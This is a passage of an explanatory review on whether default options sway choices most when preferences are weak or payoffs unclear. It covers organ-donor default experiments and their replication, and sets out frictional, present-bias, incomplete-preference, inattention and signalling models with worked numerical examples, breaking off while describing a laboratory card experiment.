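# Do default options matter most when preferences are weak or payoffs are unclear?

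## What a default effect is, and what the claim says about it

A default option is the outcome a person receives if they make no active choice. A new phone has a ringtone before its owner picks one, and a country has some rule about the organs of people who die without saying whether they wanted to donate. Nearly every choice has a default, because something has to happen to people who do nothing. Psychologists, economists and governments study defaults because many people stay with them, even when switching takes one click.

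When the question is whether to take part in something, the default can point either way. Under opt-in, the default is not taking part, and people who want to join must act. Under opt-out, the default is taking part, and people who want to leave must act. A designer can also remove the default and make everyone pick an option before going on, a design known as active choice. (The same phrase covers any choice a person makes other than by doing nothing, so someone who cancels an automatic enrolment has made an active choice too.)

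The default effect is the difference, in percentage points, between the share of people who choose an option when it is the default and the share who choose it when it is not. A common claim is that this difference is large when people care little about a choice or know little about its payoffs, and small when the stakes are high and people have firm views. If the claim is right, defaults are fairly harmless, because anyone with a serious reason to opt out will do so. Otherwise, people can stay with a badly chosen default even when it harms them a lot.

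### An experiment with organ donors

*Defaults and Donation Decisions* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2004) describes an online experiment, first published in 2003, in which 161 people were asked whether they would be organ donors. In the opt-in version of the question, people imagined that they had just moved to a state where the default was not to be a donor, and they could confirm or change that status. The opt-out version was identical except that the default was to be a donor. A neutral version had no default and required an answer. The consent rate was 42% with the opt-in version, 82% with the opt-out version and 79% with the neutral version, so the default effect was 40 percentage points.

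If nobody picks an option just to defy the default, the 42% consent rate under opt-in estimates the share of people who would consent under either default, and the 18% refusal rate under opt-out estimates the share who would refuse under either. The other 40% end up wherever the default puts them. The popular claim is that these people tend to have weak preferences or be unsure of the payoffs.

The neutral question drew consent from 79%, which hints that most of the people swayed by the default were not indifferent. Of the 40 people in every hundred whom the default swayed, about 37 said yes when they had to answer. If they had been indifferent and answered at random, closer to 20 would have. Johnson and Goldstein's explanation is that many people have no preference about donation until someone asks, and then construct one. On that view, the wording of the question can shape the answer even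 on a serious subject.

These numbers are rough, though, because each version had only about 50 people if the groups were about equal. In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a much larger sample and a preregistered analysis plan. Of the 1,920 Americans who took part, 1,446 answered the original question. Consent was 62.5% under opt-in, 73.5% under opt-out and 69.7% with no default. The default effect was therefore 11 points, about a quarter of the original. The two estimates' margins of error do not overlap, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Small studies with striking results may be more likely to be published, which would make the first estimate too high. More Americans may also have made up their minds by the time of the repeat, in which case we would expect a smaller effect if the popular claim is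 true. The two experiments cannot show which explanation is right.

Both were about hypothetical registrations. When Kessler and Roth (2025), in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, let Massachusetts residents change their real donor status, no more people registered with a yes-or-no question than with an opt-in box. This is a reason not to treat the 79% as a measure of what people truly want.

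### Why a default might move anyone

*Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) sets out three reasons why people might stay with a default. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) calls them endorsement, ease and endowment.

Endorsement means that people read the default as advice. A newcomer who learns that the state enrols everyone as a donor may conclude that policymakers think donation is right, or that most people there are content with it. The advice loses its influence if people suspect the motives of whoever set the default.

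Ease means that staying with the default saves effort. Some of that effort is physical, such as finding, filling in and posting a form. The rest is the mental work of deciding what one wants, which for organ donation includes thinking about one's own death. In the online experiment, participants could change the answer with a single click, so physical effort can explain very little of the result, but the mental effort of deciding remained.

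Endowment means that people feel the default is already theirs and judge the alternative by what they would have to give up. Psychologists have found that losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, a pattern they call loss aversion. Johnson and Goldstein apply it to organ donation. A person who starts as a non-donor sees becoming a donor as gaining the satisfaction of helping but losing an intact body. A person who starts as a donor would instead lose that satisfaction by opting out, so the default determines which consideration counts as the loss.

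These channels matter to the popular claim because different conditions should weaken each one. Dinner and colleagues observe that if defaults work because switching takes effort, they should matter most when the stakes are small, unless people fail to match their effort to the importance of the decision. Advice is useful only to people who don't already know which option is better, whatever the stakes. Endowment presumably has the most influence when a person has not yet decided how much each consideration counts. So "defaults matter most when people don't care" could be true of one channel and false of another.

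### Five conditions inside one claim

*Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a Behavioral Scientist essay for general readers by members of the team behind the 2019 paper, argues that defaults may sway people more when they care less about the choice. Its examples are search engines, about which few people feel strongly, and environmental attitudes, about which many do. The essay goes further than the research behind it. Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results, with an average default effect of about 27 points in the yes-or-no choices, and found larger effects in consumer decisions and smaller ones in environmental decisions. They wrote that they could only speculate about why. They had wanted to examine preference strength, among other variables, but lacked the data.

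Other scholars have put the claim differently. Sunstein (2017), in *Nudges that fail*, names strong prior preferences and successful persuasion in the opposite direction as the two main reasons why default rules have less effect than the people who set them hoped. de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021), in *Nudgeability*, propose that the effect of a default follows an inverted U as preferences range from firmly against the default option to firmly for it. People who firmly want the default option would choose it anyway, and people who firmly want the alternative will choose that, so the default moves those in the middle. They add that some people in the middle are indifferent and others are torn, and that there are too few studies for a strong conclusion.

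Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, argues almost the reverse about uncertainty. Drawing on retirement savings and bank overdrafts, she holds that a protective default will not stick when firms have a motive to oppose it and access to the customer, when the decision is confusing, and when customers are unsure what they want. People who are unsure are more likely to keep a default, but a salesman can also talk them out of it more easily. That is a good reason to treat uncertainty separately from indifference.

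In fact the popular claim runs together at least five conditions, and each can hold without the other four.

A person has a weak preference when they find their preferred option only slightly better than the alternative. Suppose an employee's firm will move her to Lyon unless she asks to stay in Lille. She has lived in both cities and, after weeks of thought, has concluded that she would be almost equally happy in either. Her preference is weak even though the choice will shape her life and she is clear about what she thinks.

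Preference uncertainty means not knowing which option one prefers, even when the facts are clear. A patient with throat cancer may understand that surgery offers a better chance of cure and that radiotherapy is more likely to spare his voice, and still not know which he wants. He is not indifferent, and the stakes are high. Organ donation seems to be like this for many people. Johnson and Goldstein report that when Virginia made its residents answer the question, more than 24% would not state a preference.

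A person has poor payoff information when they don't know enough about the consequences of each option. For example, a householder may be determined to get the cheaper of two electricity tariffs but be unable to work out from the price sheets which one will cost less over a winter. His aim is firm and the saving is worth having, but he doesn't know which tariff offers it.

Low engagement means that the person does not notice the choice or think about it. For example, a man who moved away last year may still be paying for a gym in his old city. He knows what it costs, and if asked, he would immediately say that he wants to cancel. But he never thinks about it, and the payments add up to a large sum.

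Low stakes means that the consequences are small, counted in things an outsider could measure, such as money, health or time. A traveller who cannot bear a middle seat will change it before a forty-minute flight, although nothing much hangs on it. A firm preference about a trivial matter is quite ordinary, and there is a small instance of it in the replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues. They also asked their respondents whether they wanted to hear about further health surveys, about as minor a question as a questionnaire can contain. When the wording was positive, 88.6% said yes under opt-in and 93.1% under opt-out, a default effect of 4.5 points against 11 for organ donation. People who take surveys for pay presumably know that they want more of them. (When the wording was negative, the difference ran the other way, and over both wordings together there was no sign of a default effect.)

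In everyday life these conditions often occur together, which is why one sentence can seem to cover them all. Someone choosing a search engine probably has little at stake, a slight preference, hardly any information and no interest in the question. If that person keeps the default, we can't tell which of the four conditions caused it, and the finding is a poor guide to how the patient with throat cancer will choose.

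### The prediction, and what would count against it

If the claim is right, the default effect should shrink as any one of these conditions becomes less pronounced. It should be smaller among people with strong preferences than among people with weak ones, and smaller among people who know the payoffs than among people who don't.

Testing this requires comparing the default effects in two groups. Suppose that 20% of people with slight preferences take part under opt-in and 70% under opt-out, while the figures for people with strong preferences are 45% and 55%. The default effect is 50 points in the first group and 10 in the second, so the prediction holds. If the figures for people with strong preferences were 30% and 80%, the effect would be 50 points in both groups and the prediction would fail, even though people with strong preferences took part more often. It would fail more clearly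 if the effect grew with preference strength. One small study that finds no clear difference between two groups is weak evidence either way, because a difference between two differences is hard to measure precisely.

Because of the inverted U, preference strength has to mean distance from indifference, in either direction. A researcher who ranks people only by how much they favour the default option puts firm opponents at one end and firm supporters at the other, and may find no steady trend even though the default strongly affects the people in between.

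The claim becomes impossible to refute when the strength of people's preferences is inferred from the default effect itself. Johnson and Goldstein reason that defaults would have little effect if preferences about organ donation were strong, so the far higher consent rates in countries with opt-out laws mean that those preferences must be weak or unformed. They may well be right, but their reasoning assumes the claim, so the same result can't be used as evidence for it. De Ridder and colleagues point to studies that made the opposite inference. When a nudge did nothing, the researchers attributed the failure to strong existing preferences, which they inferred after the event. A proper test has to establish whether preferences are weak or payoffs unclear independently of the default effect, for example by asking people beforehand, setting a sum of money that they lose by staying with the default,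 or randomly assigning them more or less information.

A large default effect in a high-stakes choice therefore counts against only the part of the claim about stakes. It does not show whether the people affected had firm preferences, understood the options or ever thought about the choice.

The evidence comes from experiments, financial records, and medical trials. Laboratory and field experiments vary or measure one of the conditions. Workplace pension and Medicare records can be used to calculate the cost of staying with the default in dollars. Medical trials cover the decisions with the highest stakes. Meta-analyses pool many such studies, but few of the original studies measured any of the five conditions directly.

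## Theory: why people with weak preferences should stay with the default

The popular claim rests on the idea that choosing takes effort, so a person who would gain little by choosing may sensibly not bother. In what economists call frictional models, people leave the default when the gain exceeds the effort of choosing. Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* that economists usually use such models when they spell out their assumptions about defaults.

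### A cost of choosing

A person will end up with either option A or option B. Let v be how much more they value A than B, in dollars, so v is negative if they prefer B. Let c be the cost of making an active choice, including filling in forms and thinking.

A person values A more than B by v, which is negative if they prefer B, and switching away from the default costs c. If B is the default, they switch to A only if v is greater than c. If A is the default, they switch to B only if v is less than −c. People whose v is above c therefore get A either way, and people whose v is below −c get B either way. The default effect is the share of people whose v lies between −c and c.

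Suppose ten employees have a choice of two dental plans, and the cost of choosing is $20. Five prefer plan A, by $100, $60, $30, $15 and $10, and five prefer plan B, by $5, $10, $40, $80 and $200. If B is the default, three employees switch to A. If A is the default, three switch to B and seven keep A. The default therefore changes A's share by 40 percentage points, entirely because of the four employees whose preferences are worth less than $20. None of those four loses more than $15 by keeping the default. Nobody in this model loses more than the cost of choosing by keeping a default, which is why people who accept the model think defaults are fairly harmless.

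With many people, it is convenient to assume that v follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. If the average person is indifferent and the standard deviation of v is σ, the default effect is

2Φ(c/σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. The effect is 68 points when c/σ is 1, 38 points when it is 0.5 and 20 points when it is 0.25. Only the ratio matters. Halving the effort of choosing reduces the default effect exactly as much as doubling everyone's preference strength.

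The effect also shrinks when most people lean the same way. If c and σ are both 1, the default effect is 68 points when the average v is 0, 48 points when it is 1, 16 points when it is 2 and about 2 points when it is 3. At an average of 3, nearly everyone wants A enough to switch to it if it isn't the default. The figures are the same if the average person leans towards B, so the effect follows the inverted U that de Ridder and colleagues proposed.

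The organ-donor experiments allow a rough check. If preferences follow a normal curve, the consent rates under opt-in and opt-out determine c/σ and the average preference. These predict the consent rate when everyone has to answer, since then only the sign of v matters. The predicted rate is 64% for Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, well below the observed 79%, and 68% for Chandrashekar and colleagues' experiment, close to the observed 69.7%. Johnson and Goldstein's experiment was smaller, so the mismatch there may be chance.

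The five conditions in the popular claim enter the model in different ways. A weak preference is a v close to zero. Preference uncertainty raises c, because working out what one wants is part of the effort.

Raising the stakes multiplies everyone's v. If the stakes rise tenfold when c/σ starts at 1, the default effect falls from 68 points to 8. But higher-stakes decisions are often harder too, which raises c. If c triples at the same time, the effect falls only to 24 points, and if c also rises tenfold, the effect doesn't fall at all. So even in the frictional model, higher stakes weaken a default only if they grow faster than the difficulty of the choice.

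Poor information about payoffs affects choices by changing people's estimates of v. Suppose people know little, so their sensible estimates of v cluster around the average, with half the spread of the true values. If c/σ is 0.5 for well-informed people, it is effectively 1 for these people, and the default effect rises from 38 points to 68. The limit on losses also disappears. A person who would gain $500 by switching, but estimates the gain at $10, stays with the default and forgoes the $500.

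Endowment fits the model less well because its effect need not weaken as the stakes rise. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, a person who has A by default will swap it only for something worth more than twice as much, whether A is worth $10 or $10,000. Endorsement changes v itself.

The model has no place for low engagement. Everyone in it has noticed the choice and weighed it up.

### Putting it off

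In practice, leaving the default takes effort today, the gain arrives in small amounts over months or years, and the person can always put it off until tomorrow. The argument so far has left out this timing by assuming a single decision in which the effort and the gain come at the same time.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, work out what follows if people have present bias, meaning that they give extra weight to whatever happens now. In their model a person counts today's costs and benefits in full and multiplies everything later by a factor β, which is less than 1. (Ordinary discounting, by a factor δ for each period, comes on top.)

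Suppose that moving to a cheaper insurance policy takes an unpleasant hour, which the customer would pay $40 to avoid, and saves $4 a day. Let β be 0.9. The hour costs her $40 if she switches today, but she values the cost at only $36 if she switches tomorrow. Waiting also loses her a day's savings, which she values at $3.60 because they would arrive later. Waiting therefore looks better by 40 cents, and she faces the same choice tomorrow. If she is naive, meaning that she believes each time that she will switch tomorrow, she never switches and loses $1,460 a year.

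For a naive person with one alternative to the default, O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that she acts only if

b/c ≥ (1 − βδ)/(βδ)

where b is the gain per period. Over a single day δ is almost exactly 1, so with β at 0.9 the daily gain has to be at least 11% of the cost, or $4.44 in this example. Without present bias, half a cent a day would be enough.

The customer's decision therefore depends on the loss from a short delay and hardly at all on the long-run gain. She may stay with the default even when switching would be worth 36 times the effort in the first year. If she could switch on only one day a year, she would do it, because missing that day would mean a year's delay and cost her $1,460.

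The result depends on naivety. A person who knows that she will put things off again can see that if she doesn't act today, she may never act, so she delays only briefly, if at all. Rabin and O'Donoghue, in *Doing It Now or Later*, show that when costs are immediate, a small present bias can severely harm only naive people. But O'Donoghue and Rabin show that for anyone who underestimates her present bias even slightly, there are some choices she would put off forever.

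With one alternative to the default, a bigger gain still makes procrastination less likely, so the popular claim holds in a weaker form. With several alternatives, the claim can fail. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example in which β is 0.6 and δ is 0.8. A person can do a quick task that costs nothing and brings 11 per period, or a thorough one that costs 40 and brings 20 per period. She does the quick task at once. If both benefits double, the thorough task becomes more attractive, so she plans to do that instead, but its cost is high enough that she puts it off forever and ends up with nothing. If the benefits double again, she does the thorough task immediately.

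Their practical example is a saver with $10,000 in an account that pays 1% interest, who knows of an easy way to earn 6%. Because retirement matters so much, she resolves to find the very best account, perhaps one paying 6.2%, and never gets round to looking. After thirty years she has about $13,500, when she could have had about $57,000 at 6% or $61,000 at 6.2%. If she had only $1,000 to invest, she might have taken the easy 6% at once.

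Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) reach a gentler conclusion in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* because they assume that people understand their own weaknesses. In their model, an employee starts at a default rate of pension saving and in each period loses an amount proportional to the square of the gap between that rate and her ideal one. The effort of switching varies at random, since some weeks are busier than others, and she switches when it falls below a cutoff. Waiting can be sensible even without present bias, because a more convenient time may come. Present bias lowers the cutoff, so she waits longer.

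The table below gives the average number of periods until she leaves the default, using the range of costs and the scale of losses in Carroll and colleagues' illustrations. A value of 1 means that she leaves at once.

| Gap between ideal and default saving rate | No present bias (β = 1) | Present bias (β = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 8.7 | 16.1 |
| 2 points | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| 4 points | 2.2 | 3.1 |
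| 12 points | 1 | 1 |

In this version, employees with stronger preferences leave the default sooner, so the size of the default effect depends on when it is measured. After twelve periods, 23% of the unbiased employees with a 1-point gap are still at the default, compared with 46% of the biased ones. With a 4-point gap, almost nobody in either group is still there.

In the model, an employee with present bias whose ideal rate is 8 points from the default expects to lose slightly more in total than one whose ideal rate is 12 points away, because the employee with the larger gap leaves the default immediately while the other delays. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a default that suits almost nobody is sometimes better than a tolerable one, and that requiring an active choice is best when people procrastinate badly and need very different things.

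Data are needed to tell whether people are naive enough to stay with a default for years or are merely slow to switch. *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports a field experiment in which employees with more present bias were more likely to keep their assigned default.

### Options that a person cannot rank

All of these models assume that each person has some v, even if it is small or hard to work out. The patient torn between surgery and radiotherapy may not have one. Economists call such preferences incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options the person neither prefers one nor finds them equally good.

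Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, builds a theory of defaults on this idea, although he writes of the status quo. He starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. A person facing uncertainty has a set of probabilities that seem reasonable to her. She prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. Bewley also assumes what he calls inertia, meaning that she leaves the status quo only for an option she prefers to it.

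Suppose an investment gains $100 if a new shop succeeds and loses $60 if it fails, so it breaks even on average when the chance of success is 37.5%. One investor knows only that the chance is between 30% and 60%. At 30% the investment loses $12 on average, and at 60% it gains $36. If she starts without it, she doesn't buy, because it might be a bad bet. If she starts with it, she doesn't sell, because it might be a good one. The default completely determines whether she holds the investment, even though choosing takes her no money or effort.

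She would make the same choice if every sum in the example were a thousand times larger, so on this theory the stakes don't matter as long as both sides of the choice scale up together. Better terms or better information could change her choice. If the gain were $150 instead of $100, the investment would make money on average even at a 30% chance, and she would buy it. She would also buy it at the original terms if she learned that the chance was at least 40%. The theory therefore supports the popular claim about payoff information but not the one about stakes.

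Bewley's theory is about unknown probabilities, whereas the patient knows the odds but not how much his voice matters to him. The same reasoning applies if a range of weights he might reasonably give his voice replaces the range of probabilities. Surgery is better for some of these weights and radiotherapy is better for others, so he stays with whatever treatment his doctors have planned.

Bewley argues that inertia isn't irrational, but he treats it as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality, not a consequence of it. A person who can't rank two options could just as reasonably pick either. Inertia does protect people from trading in a circle and paying a little at each step, which may happen if they choose haphazardly among options they can't rank but can't happen if they move only for a clear improvement.

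*Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005) generalizes the standard theory of rational choice to allow a bias towards one's current position. In their later *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013), a person's starting point limits which options she will consider, and she picks the best of those. For example, an employee might look only at health plans that cover everything her present plan covers, and so never consider a plan that drops one item, however much she would gain from it.

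*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, October 2026) connects conflict between options with attention. It models a person who compares options attribute by attribute, such as the price and the camera of a phone, and attends to each attribute with some probability. Under the paper's multiplicative rule, an option's chance of being chosen is the product of one factor per attribute. If the option ranks first on an attribute, the factor is the probability that she attends to that attribute. Otherwise, it is the probability that she ignores the attribute, divided by the number of rival options. These chances usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that she chooses nothing, which is the default in this model.

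They prove that if she attends to each attribute with a probability above one half, and no option ranks first on all of them, then she takes the default more than half the time. The simplest case has two phones, one with the better price and the other with the better camera. If the attention probabilities are p and r, the chance that she buys either phone is p(1 − r) + r(1 − p), which equals

1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)(r − 1/2)

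Both brackets are positive, so the total is below one half. If p is 0.7 and r is 0.8, she buys a phone 38% of the time and otherwise walks away.

Closer attention makes her more likely to take the default in this example. If both probabilities are 0.55, she walks away about half the time. If both are 0.95, she walks away about 90% of the time, because she nearly always notices that each phone is better in a different way. Someone who expects attentive people to reject defaults would predict the opposite.

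However, the result depends heavily on the multiplicative rule. In an example with three options and two attributes, the default's share is 78% under that rule. Basu Mallik and colleagues also analyse an additive rule, which averages attention over the attributes and gives credit for second place. With the same preferences and attention, the default's share under the additive rule is only 25%. The multiplicative rule can also produce strange results when there is no conflict between attributes. An option that ranks first on all five attributes, with attention probabilities of 0.85 to 0.9, still loses to the default 53% of the time. The default here also means buying nothing, so the theorem does not directly cover a person whose employer has already put her in one of the plans on offer.

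### People who never notice the choice

A man who keeps paying for a gym in his old city knows what he wants and could cancel in ten minutes, so neither the effort of choosing nor incomplete preferences can easily explain his behavior.

Handel and Schwartzstein (2018), in *Frictions or Mental Gaps*, separate the two kinds of explanation. Frictions include the costs of searching and switching, and rational inattention, in which people decide how much attention to give something based on what they are likely to gain from it. Mental gaps arise when people have mistaken beliefs about the world or don't think of something relevant. Handel and Schwartzstein found that most of the highly cited studies they reviewed had assumed one mechanism without testing it against the others.

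In a mental-gap model of defaults, people leave when something happens to draw their attention, whatever the gain. Let q be the share of people who never notice the choice, and suppose that the rest behave as in the frictional model, with a default effect of F. The people who don't notice end up wherever the default puts them, so they contribute all of q. The others contribute F in proportion to their numbers. The total is

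default effect = q + (1 − q)F

| Frictional effect (F) | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 points | 68 | 84 | 97 |
| 38 points | 38 | 69 | 94 |
| 20 points | 20 | 60 | 92 |
| 2 points | 2 | 51 | 90 |

Going from weak preferences (top row) to strong ones (bottom row) cuts the default effect from 68 points to 2 when q is 0, but only from 97 points to 90 when q is 0.9. Stronger preferences still reduce the effect when q is 0.9, so the popular claim is technically true, but it is nearly useless as a guide to where defaults are weak.

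The people who make up the share q may be inattentive only temporarily. Suppose that each month a bank statement or a remark from a friend has a 2% chance of reminding someone of the choice, regardless of how much they would gain. After one year 78% of people still haven't thought about it, and after five years 30% haven't. Even among people with equally large gains, some will leave the default much earlier than others purely by luck.

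In the mental-gap model, there is also no limit on how much people can lose by staying with a bad default. Those who stay are a random selection, and some of them lose a lot, whereas in the frictional model those who stay are the people the default hurts least. If frictions explain default effects, it may be enough to make choosing easy or to require an active choice. If mental gaps explain them, the designer has to work out which option is best for people and make it the default, as Brot-Goldberg and colleagues argue.

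### What separates the two models

The best way to distinguish the models is to test whether people who have more to gain from leaving the default are more likely to leave it. The size of the default effect doesn't distinguish them, since a 90-point effect could result from either a large c or a large q.

Suppose an insurer randomly assigns customers to one of two default plans, one $50 a year worse than the best plan available and the other $500 worse. Customers value the effort of choosing at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $1,000. Under the frictional model, 5% of the first group and 50% of the second leave. If customers instead notice the choice by chance and always switch when they do, both groups leave at the same rate, say 10%. Random assignment matters because customers in the worse plan might otherwise differ from the others in how attentive they are or what they know.

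Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose*, point to another way to tell the models apart. Suppose an insurer moves its customers to a cheaper plan unless they object. If they had stayed in their old plan only because changing plans is a nuisance, many should object, since the move forces that nuisance on them. If they had stayed because they weren't paying attention, they will stay in the new plan too.

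Neither test is conclusive. If people are no more likely to act when the gain is larger, nearly everyone's cost of choosing might exceed the largest gain in the data. Naive procrastination can also look like inattention, because the gain from acting today instead of tomorrow is small even when the yearly gain is large. A deadline helps distinguish the two, since procrastinators tend to act just before it and people who haven't noticed the choice don't, unless the reminder itself catches their attention. People with incomplete preferences are also no more likely to act when the stakes rise on both sides of the choice. But they should leave a default that is worse in every respect, as long as they notice it.

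Another test is to follow the same people over time. If each person has a fixed cost of choosing, those who act when the gain is small should act again whenever it is larger. If attention comes and goes, the same person will sometimes leave a mildly bad default one year and stay in a much worse one the next. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues applied this test and the test of gains to Medicare drug plans, and their results favour the mental-gap model.

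## Theory and laboratory tests: the default as advice when payoffs are unclear

A default can serve as advice, because whoever chose it may have known something. The frictional model leaves this out and treats a default purely as an obstacle. A new employee enrolled by default in a pension fund that holds 60% shares may suppose that her employer took advice before picking it. If she knows little about investing, she has a good reason to keep the fund, even if switching took no effort. This endorsement channel is the most direct argument for the popular claim that defaults matter most when payoffs are unclear.

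### What people read into a default

McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. They argued that if people who favour donation also tend to favour making it the default, then a policymaker's choice of default is evidence of what the policymaker favours, and residents who notice this can treat the default as a recommendation. The experiments supported both claims. People who were more willing to be donors were more likely to think that others should be donors and that enrolment should be the default. When participants learned which default policymakers had set, they inferred whether the policymakers would enrol themselves and whether the policymakers thought others should.

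*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered replication with 602 Americans, repeated three of the four experiments and confirmed the results of all three. It also added a version in which the policymakers set no default. Participants still inferred what the policymakers thought, so setting no default is not neutral either. They also saw an opt-in rule as closer to having no default than an opt-out rule. Enrolling everyone by default therefore seems to convey a stronger recommendation than enrolling nobody.

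That asymmetry is hard to reconcile with how people chose in the donor experiments. If defaults worked only as advice, the opt-out version should have moved consent further from the neutral question than the opt-in version did. Instead, opt-in lowered consent by more than opt-out raised it, both in Johnson and Goldstein's experiment and in the larger replication. Opt-out may have had less effect because most people already agreed with the advice to donate, but that would not explain the drop under opt-in, since people seem to read little advice into that rule.

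These studies are also limited because participants gave opinions about imagined policymakers, and nothing depended on whether they were right. An experiment with money at stake can show whether people act on what they infer from a default and whether doing so is wise.

Shoppers have more reason to be suspicious of defaults than citizens do. If a website has already ticked the three-year warranty, a buyer may conclude that the warranty earns the shop the most. Brown and Krishna (2004), in *The Skeptical Shopper*, call this knowledge of how sellers behave "marketplace metacognition". They argue that it can make a default backfire, so that fewer people choose an option when it is the default than when it isn't. In their two experiments, the size and even the direction of the default effect depended on whether buyers had this knowledge in mind and how it changed their interpretation of the default.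 Accounts based on endowment or limited mental effort don't predict that a default will backfire, so if one does, people must be interpreting it.

### When to follow a default that contradicts your own view

Suppose a person is choosing between two options, each equally likely to be the better one for him. The person who sets the default, the setter, has evidence that points to the better option with probability q. She is honest and sets the default to the option her evidence points to. The chooser has his own independent evidence, which points to the better option with probability x.

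If the default agrees with his own evidence, he has nothing to decide. If they disagree, one of them must be wrong. The setter is right and he is wrong with probability q(1 − x). The setter is wrong and he is right with probability (1 − q)x. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the default is the better option, given that they disagree, is

q(1 − x) / [q(1 − x) + (1 − q)x]

This is more than one half when q(1 − x) > (1 − q)x, which simplifies to q > x. So he should follow a default that conflicts with his own evidence only if the setter's evidence is better.

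Suppose the person who sets a default is right 70% of the time. If someone's own evidence is right 60% of the time and points to a different option, the chance that the default is correct is 0.28/0.46, or 61%, so he should keep it. If his evidence is right 90% of the time, the chance falls to 0.07/0.34, or 21%, and he should opt out.

Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2013), in *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects*, build a fuller model of the same idea, based on Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 theory of strategic communication. They prove that better-informed people respond less to any given default. With only two options and an honest setter, everyone who knows less than the setter takes the default, whichever option it is, and everyone who knows more ignores it. The default effect is therefore 100 percentage points in the first group and 0 in the second, and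 for the whole population it equals the share of people who know less than the setter.

This supports the popular claim about payoff information, but it also suggests that a little information may change nothing. If q is 0.7, a leaflet that improves people's own evidence from 0.55 to 0.65 leaves them all following the default, while one that improves it from 0.65 to 0.75 leads them all to follow their own evidence instead. An experiment that gives people some facts and finds the default effect unchanged may not have given them enough.

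The rule doesn't depend on the stakes. If both payoffs become a thousand times larger, a person who should follow the default still should. Higher stakes matter only if they lead the chooser or whoever sets the default to learn more. An employee may study the options more carefully for a pension than for a brand of coffee, but so may the employer who sets the default.

It does matter whether one mistake is worse than the other. Consider a householder who is 90% sure that her street doesn't flood, but whose insurer includes flood cover by default and is right about who needs it 70% of the time. Taking the default into account, the chance that she needs the cover is 21%. She should still keep it if going without cover she needs would cost her more than about four times as much as paying for cover she doesn't need.

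The rule also assumes that the default is good advice for the individual. If 60% of patients with some illness would be better off with surgery, given what they care about, and 40% with radiotherapy, a hospital that knows these proportions but nothing about the individual patient can be right at most 60% of the time. When people want very different things, even a well-informed setter gives weak advice, and a patient with only a modest sense of what he wants should trust himself. The setter's knowledge is much more useful when people want much the same thing but don't know how to get it, as with low fees on a savings fund. A patient who can't decide how much his voice matters to him can learn from the default what his doctors think suits most people, but he still has to work out whether he is like them.

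### Setters with interests of their own

All of that assumed an honest setter. In Altmann and colleagues' model, the setter's payoff has two parts. One is the person's payoff multiplied by μ, which measures how much the setter cares about them. The other is a private gain that rises as the person takes more of what the setter is promoting, for example by buying a bigger insurance policy. People know μ, so they know how far to trust the setter.

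When the setter hardly cares about the person choosing, the default conveys nothing. Suppose people choose between red and black, either of which may be better for them, and the setter profits whenever they pick red. If people believed a red default meant she had evidence for red, some would follow it, so she would gain by always setting red, whatever her evidence. But then the default's colour would have no connection with her evidence, and people who realised this should ignore it.

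If μ is large enough, however, she reports her evidence honestly even though her interests still differ somewhat from theirs, because the loss she would feel from misleading them outweighs her private gain. For values of μ in between, several patterns of behaviour can be self-consistent. Altmann and colleagues concentrate on the most informative one, which is also the best for both sides. In that pattern, as μ rises, she sets defaults more honestly, or at least no less honestly, and people respond to them more strongly.

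In practice a person often doesn't know which kind of setter he faces. Suppose that half of all setters are honest, with evidence that is right 80% of the time, and the other half always set red. He will see a red default 90% of the time when red is better and 60% of the time when black is better. A red default is therefore right with probability 0.9/1.5, or 60%. Only an honest setter would set black, so a black default is right 80% of the time. Someone whose own evidence is right 70% of the time should follow a black default that contradicts his evidence but ignore a red one that does. A default that goes against a dishonest setter's interest, such as a shop leaving the warranty unticked, is as reliable as one from an honest adviser.

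The model alone does not explain Brown and Krishna's backfiring default, because the worst a selfish setter can do in it is be ignored, which makes the default effect zero. The effect is negative only if the default is a reliable sign of the worse option. Suppose a phone company defaults buyers into the worse of two contracts 70% of the time. A buyer whose own evidence slightly favours the default, and is right 60% of the time, should still reject it, because there is only a 39% chance that it suits him. If every buyer reasoned like this, the company would switch its default to the other contract. But it has no reason to switch if most customers keep whatever they get. So a few sceptics can continue to benefit from avoiding defaults as long as most people don't think about who set them, which seems true of many markets.

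### The card experiment

Altmann and colleagues tested the model in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. The figures here come from their 2013 working paper, which reports a single experiment. The published version appeared in 2025.

The 288 participants, mostly undergraduates, played 50 rounds in pairs that changed from round to round. In each round the computer dealt nine cards, each equally likely to be red or black, and one member of the pair, the chooser, had to say which colour was in the majority. A correct answer earned 50 points, worth half a euro. The other member, the setter, received a message naming the majority colour, which everyone knew was right 80% of the time, and then set "more red" or "more black" as the default. The chooser could accept the default with one click, or opt out and pick a colour on the next screen, with no time limit, so the effort of opting out could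 explain very little of any tendency to keep the default.

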